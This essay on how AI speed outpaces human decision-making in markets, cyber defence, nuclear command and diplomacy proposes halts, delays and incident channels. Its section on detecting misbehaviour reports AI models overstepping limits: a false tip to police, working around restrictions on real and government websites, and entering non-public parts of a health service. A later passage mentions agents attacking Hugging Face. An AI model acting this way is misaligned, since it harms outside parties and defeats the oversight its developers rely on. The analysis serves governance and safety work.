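Suppose a government gives itself 72 hours to decide how to respond to a foreign AI project. No committee could keep up with AI systems in that time, because one that thinks 10 times as fast as people would get the equivalent of 30 days of thought, and one that thinks 100 times as fast would get 300 days.

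These figures are too high for most purposes, because thinking is only part of most tasks. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, corrects for this. It is the same formula that limits how much faster coding can speed up software work:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Here p is the share of the task that consists of thinking, and k is how many times faster the AI does that part. If 80% of a task is thinking and the AI does it 100 times faster, the whole task goes about 4.8 times faster (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.008)). So in 72 hours, the AI would do about 14 days of human work instead of 300.

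| Share of the task that is thinking | Human work done in 72 hours, thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 days | 5.9 days |
| 80% | 11 days | 14 days |
| 99% | 28 days | 151 days |
| 100% | 30 days | 300 days |

Developing new weapons hardware belongs in the top row or above it, while hacking and online persuasion belong near the bottom. Governments therefore have the least time to respond to attacks that happen entirely inside computers. The left-hand column is more realistic for now, because the models of 2026 write at roughly 4 to 12 times human speed.

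The formula assumes that the slow part of the task stays the same. An AI system might shorten that part too, for example by choosing experiments so well that it needs fewer, or by running many copies side by side. The table helps show where speed matters, but it is a poor guide to how much.

### Seconds to hours: markets and networks

The stock market has already had a crisis that moved too fast for people. On May 6, 2010, an American fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' programs began rapidly trading the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the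 fund's program sold faster.

The price fell about 3% in four minutes and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Some of the pressure to sell eased, buyers returned, and the price stabilised and then recovered. The program took about 20 minutes to complete its sale, while an earlier sale of the same size, partly managed by hand, had taken more than five hours.

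The people who protected the market made their decisions beforehand, when they designed the safeguard, and nobody made one during the five-second pause. The pause didn't cover individual shares, where trading remained chaotic for about another quarter of an hour. More than 20,000 trades that afternoon took place at prices over 60% away from those of a few moments earlier. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

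**Firms under attack** now have similarly little time. Finding a way to exploit a new software flaw now typically takes hours, not months, so a firm that installs updates once a month may leave a known flaw open to attack for weeks.

Reported attacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Investigators think many of these breaches involved AI, but a single break-in at a shared supplier could also produce many reports. On December 5, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026), the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

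The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. That is fairly good news for firms, because they can prepare for familiar attacks. A firm can install security updates automatically and let the engineer on duty at 3 a.m. disconnect a server without phoning the chief executive. If the engineer is wrong, the firm loses a few hours of business before reconnecting the server.

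### Seconds to hours: weapons

*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes proposals from a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Experts in the dialogue warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the government under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the interference.

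Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in the dialogue, describes how this could happen by accident. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what started it. This is much like the loop between the selling program and the other traders in 2010, except that no exchange can pause both sides.

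Speed also pressures commanders to delegate decisions to AI. If an automated attack takes two minutes and a general takes ten to approve a response, the attack will be over before the response begins. The general's rival has the same reason to delegate. Delegation is reasonable for blocking hostile traffic, since a mistake does limited harm. It is much more dangerous for a counterattack, because the other side may respond to a mistake before anyone can correct it.

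For nuclear weapons, the pressure to decide quickly depends on what a country would lose by waiting. A government with missile submarines safely at sea can absorb an attack, find out who launched it and retaliate the next day. If it fears AI has found those submarines, it might feel it has to launch within minutes or never. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal especially to weaker states that are losing ground. Their precedent is the Soviet "dead hand", a system for ordering retaliation if an attack destroyed the country's leadership.

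Some automation could give leaders more time, however. If they know that a dead hand will retaliate without them, they have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. That holds only if the automatic system never misfires. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. A rule that treated every such warning as real would have been disastrous.

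Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might make some decisions more rationally than frightened people. But they cite the scholar Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI system programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Adversaries could also manipulate the system.

Keeping a person in charge does not remove the time pressure either. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. A president with six minutes to decide may be worse off with forty AI-written assessments than with a single page.

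### Days to weeks: noticing what a model did

A developer can usually act fast once it knows that a model is misbehaving. Anthropic stopped the contractors' misuse of its models in April within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the misuse had gone on for weeks.

A small incident in July 2026 shows how long it can take to notice an AI's misbehaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026).

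On October 9, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Usually, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports a similar case at OpenAI, in which one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

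If a company takes 60 days to notice a fault and three days to decide what to do about it, deciding instantly would save less than 5% of the total time, while noticing the fault in six days would save 86%. Anthropic's new internal models also arrived less than two months apart that autumn, so a fault that takes as long to find as the police tip did could be in the next generation before anyone knows.

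Reporting laws do little about this, because their deadlines start when the company discovers an incident. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not cover a false tip to the police, and even if it did, a reporting deadline would not have made Anthropic discover the tip sooner.

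A company could speed up detection by having people review a daily sample of its agents' contacts with outsiders, in addition to using automatic monitors. This costs money and reduces privacy somewhat, but it doesn't need a scientific breakthrough.

### Months to years: laws and treaties

If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold in two years. If a treaty takes two years to write, models could go from handling a few days' work to handling more than a year's work in that time.

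Talks on autonomous weapons have been much slower. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, which experts have two years to draft. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

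The Pentagon wants a new command for its drone efforts to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). That is about 13 months before the experts' draft is due. By the time governments vote on the rules, some will have organised their forces around the weapons the rules are supposed to limit.

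On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to move faster and develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies had signed two weeks earlier, suggests what a quick agreement may look like. It sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed it.

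The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on nuclear tests for years without success. After the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed on a partial ban in less than two weeks of talks in July 1963. The drafting was quick once the leaders wanted a treaty and had given up on the hardest question, how to verify a ban on underground tests. Governments could probably agree on some AI rules just as quickly after a bad enough scare, but an AI disaster might leave them no chance to do so.

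Military planning has the same problem with time. Generous and colleagues write that it depends on how fast a country develops its defences and how fast science gives its enemies new options. Planners could keep the two roughly in step while science moved at a predictable rate. But FourCastNet, an AI weather model, is about 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation. Faster computers alone would not have produced that gain until about 2045. Generous and colleagues consider this relevant to defence because much weapons design relies on similar simulations, and a submarine ordered today may serve until late in the century.

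### The channel between Washington and Beijing

As a first step short of a treaty, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold regular talks on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The American and Chinese governments described the AI channel in almost the same words, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows, except that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence".

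Very little is public about how the channel will work. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes found in mid-November that public documents did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, what should happen after an alert or how fast the response should be.

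The usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow created under a 1987 agreement, which can exchange messages at any hour. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that those centres pass on what a government knows about its own weapons, whereas private companies run the best AI models. Some of the year's hacking incidents became known only because the companies reported them. If a company takes two months to notice what its agents did, the government can't send an alert any sooner.

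**The reply may also be slow.** Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". That is too slow for a cyberattack but could be quick enough for a stolen or misbehaving model.

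An alert can help even without a reply. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could immediately tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But a government that had ordered it would send the same message. Beijing would have more reason to believe Washington if the United States also shut the agents down and handed over their records, though this would reveal a good deal about an American company's models.

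*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) argues for judging the US-China channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The channel has no enforcement or verification and does not limit what either country builds. That standard seems right, but to meet it the governments still need to agree on a list of reportable incidents before the first one happens.

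### Rules agreed in advance

People can best decide in seconds if they have made most of the decisions beforehand. Jiang wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and explicit rules that bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, the other expert behind the proposals, would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or most important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

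The United States and China have moved a little towards keeping humans in control of military decisions. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had extended the principle to other military decisions, meaning that no major operation would start "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

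The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to communicate about the dangers of AI and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account mentions neither a rule about military operations nor the incident channel. Summaries of such meetings are selective, so these omissions don't show that Bessent was wrong, but nobody has published a text that either side could hold the other to.

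Bessent's version also doesn't define "involved" or "major". A person can be involved by choosing a target after an hour's thought or by pressing a button to approve a machine's recommendation. Jiang therefore wants a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries can't use the same words for very different amounts of autonomy.

Even a precise rule needs someone to decide when it applies. Anthropic set a numerical threshold for the pace of its research, but the company and outside experts could still reasonably disagree about whether it had crossed that threshold. Officials should choose triggers that are easy to observe and agree beforehand on who decides whether they have been met.

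### Automatic halts

The five-second trading pause of 2010, which makes automatic halts look attractive, had unusual advantages. A single exchange controlled trading in the contract and could stop everybody at once, so nobody could gain by trading during the pause. The exchange could also restart the market as easily as it had stopped it.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped all share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time less than half an hour after opening. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. Regulators suspended the rule at once.

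A military halt could cause a similar rush. If both sides knew that their systems would stop when a conflict reached a certain level, each would want to do as much as possible before that point. An attacker might also trigger the halt to switch off the other side's defences.

Halts are much better suited to a developer's own agents, because the developer owns all the machines, as the exchange owned the market. The developer could automatically stop an agent when it contacts an unapproved outside computer, and stop the whole group when several do so within an hour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have triggered such a rule, provided they had no way to change the monitor. A false alarm during an internal test would waste some computing time, but it would do much more harm if the agents were running a hospital's records.

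### AI advisers, and who really decides

Governments could also use AI to speed up their own decisions, but Amdahl's law limits this too. If a third of a 72-hour decision is analysis and AI does the analysis 100 times faster, the decision still takes about 48 hours, because officials must also collect facts, consult allies and get ministers to agree. Cutting the consultation could save much more time, but it would also remove the chance for anyone to object.

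AI advice may still improve the decision. An AI adviser could check a claim against thousands of documents, work out how a rival might misread a move, or summarise those forty assessments on one page. But AI can be persuasive even when it is wrong, and an official with ten minutes to decide would struggle to tell good advice from bad. A second adviser from a different developer would help, since it is less likely to make the same mistake.

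The number of decisions is a problem, as well as their speed. If 10,000 agents each ask for one approval a day and a person needs five minutes to consider each request, reviewing them all takes more than 100 people working full time. With ten people, each request gets less than 30 seconds. The agents would then be making most of the decisions, even though the organisation could truthfully claim that a human approved every action.

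In November 2026, a public argument broke out over how much decision-making people should hand to AI. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

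Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

These statements conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. None of the leaders publicly argued for letting AI rule. Some employees can hold a view that their chief executive rejects, and self-driving cars do make life-critical decisions. Wang and Altman compete with Anthropic, so they had a commercial reason to distinguish themselves from it.

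Amodei's distinction works for clear cases but gives little help with borderline ones. An AI system that balances a power grid is completing a task, but in a shortage it also decides which districts lose electricity. A government could set the order of priority by vote and leave the switching to the system, which would keep the political choice with people. People would find it harder to keep that choice if the system also drafted the list of priorities, predicted the effects of each one and wrote the briefing for the legislature.

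### Slower deployment

The remaining option is to slow AI down to give people more time. Slowing the growth in ability would help lawmakers most. If time horizons doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, they would grow about threefold instead of tenfold during the year that Guterres wants for negotiations, so the rules would be less out of date when they took effect.

Limiting how fast each copy thinks would do much less in most fields. If thinking takes up 80% of the time a human spends on a task, Amdahl's law implies that slowing the AI's thinking from 100 times human speed to 10 times would reduce its overall speed advantage only from 4.8-fold to 3.6-fold. The limit would matter much only for work that is nearly all thinking, such as hacking, and hackers would ignore it.

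A better approach is often to add a step that AI can't speed up. Suppose a job would take a person 100 hours, 99 of them spent thinking. An AI system that thinks 100 times faster would finish it in about two hours. Requiring a one-day wait before the result takes effect would extend that to about 26 hours and give someone a day to review it. A bank could require this wait for unusually large transfers, and an AI developer could require it for changes to the systems that monitor its agents.

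Waiting is least practical in the most dangerous situations. A hospital that waits a day before blocking an attack will have lost its data by then, and a country at war would not agree to delay its defences unless its enemy did the same. Competition makes governments reluctant to wait even in peacetime. When Trump agreed to the incident channel, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). MAIM would add to the pressure to act early.

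Delays should apply mainly to actions that are hard to reverse and can safely wait, such as releasing a model's weights or giving agents control of a new network. Defensive actions can be automatic if someone can undo them within an hour. A retaliatory strike is hard to reverse but may seem urgent. In that case, governments gain most from making their forces and networks able to survive the first attack, so that leaders can take a day to find out what happened.
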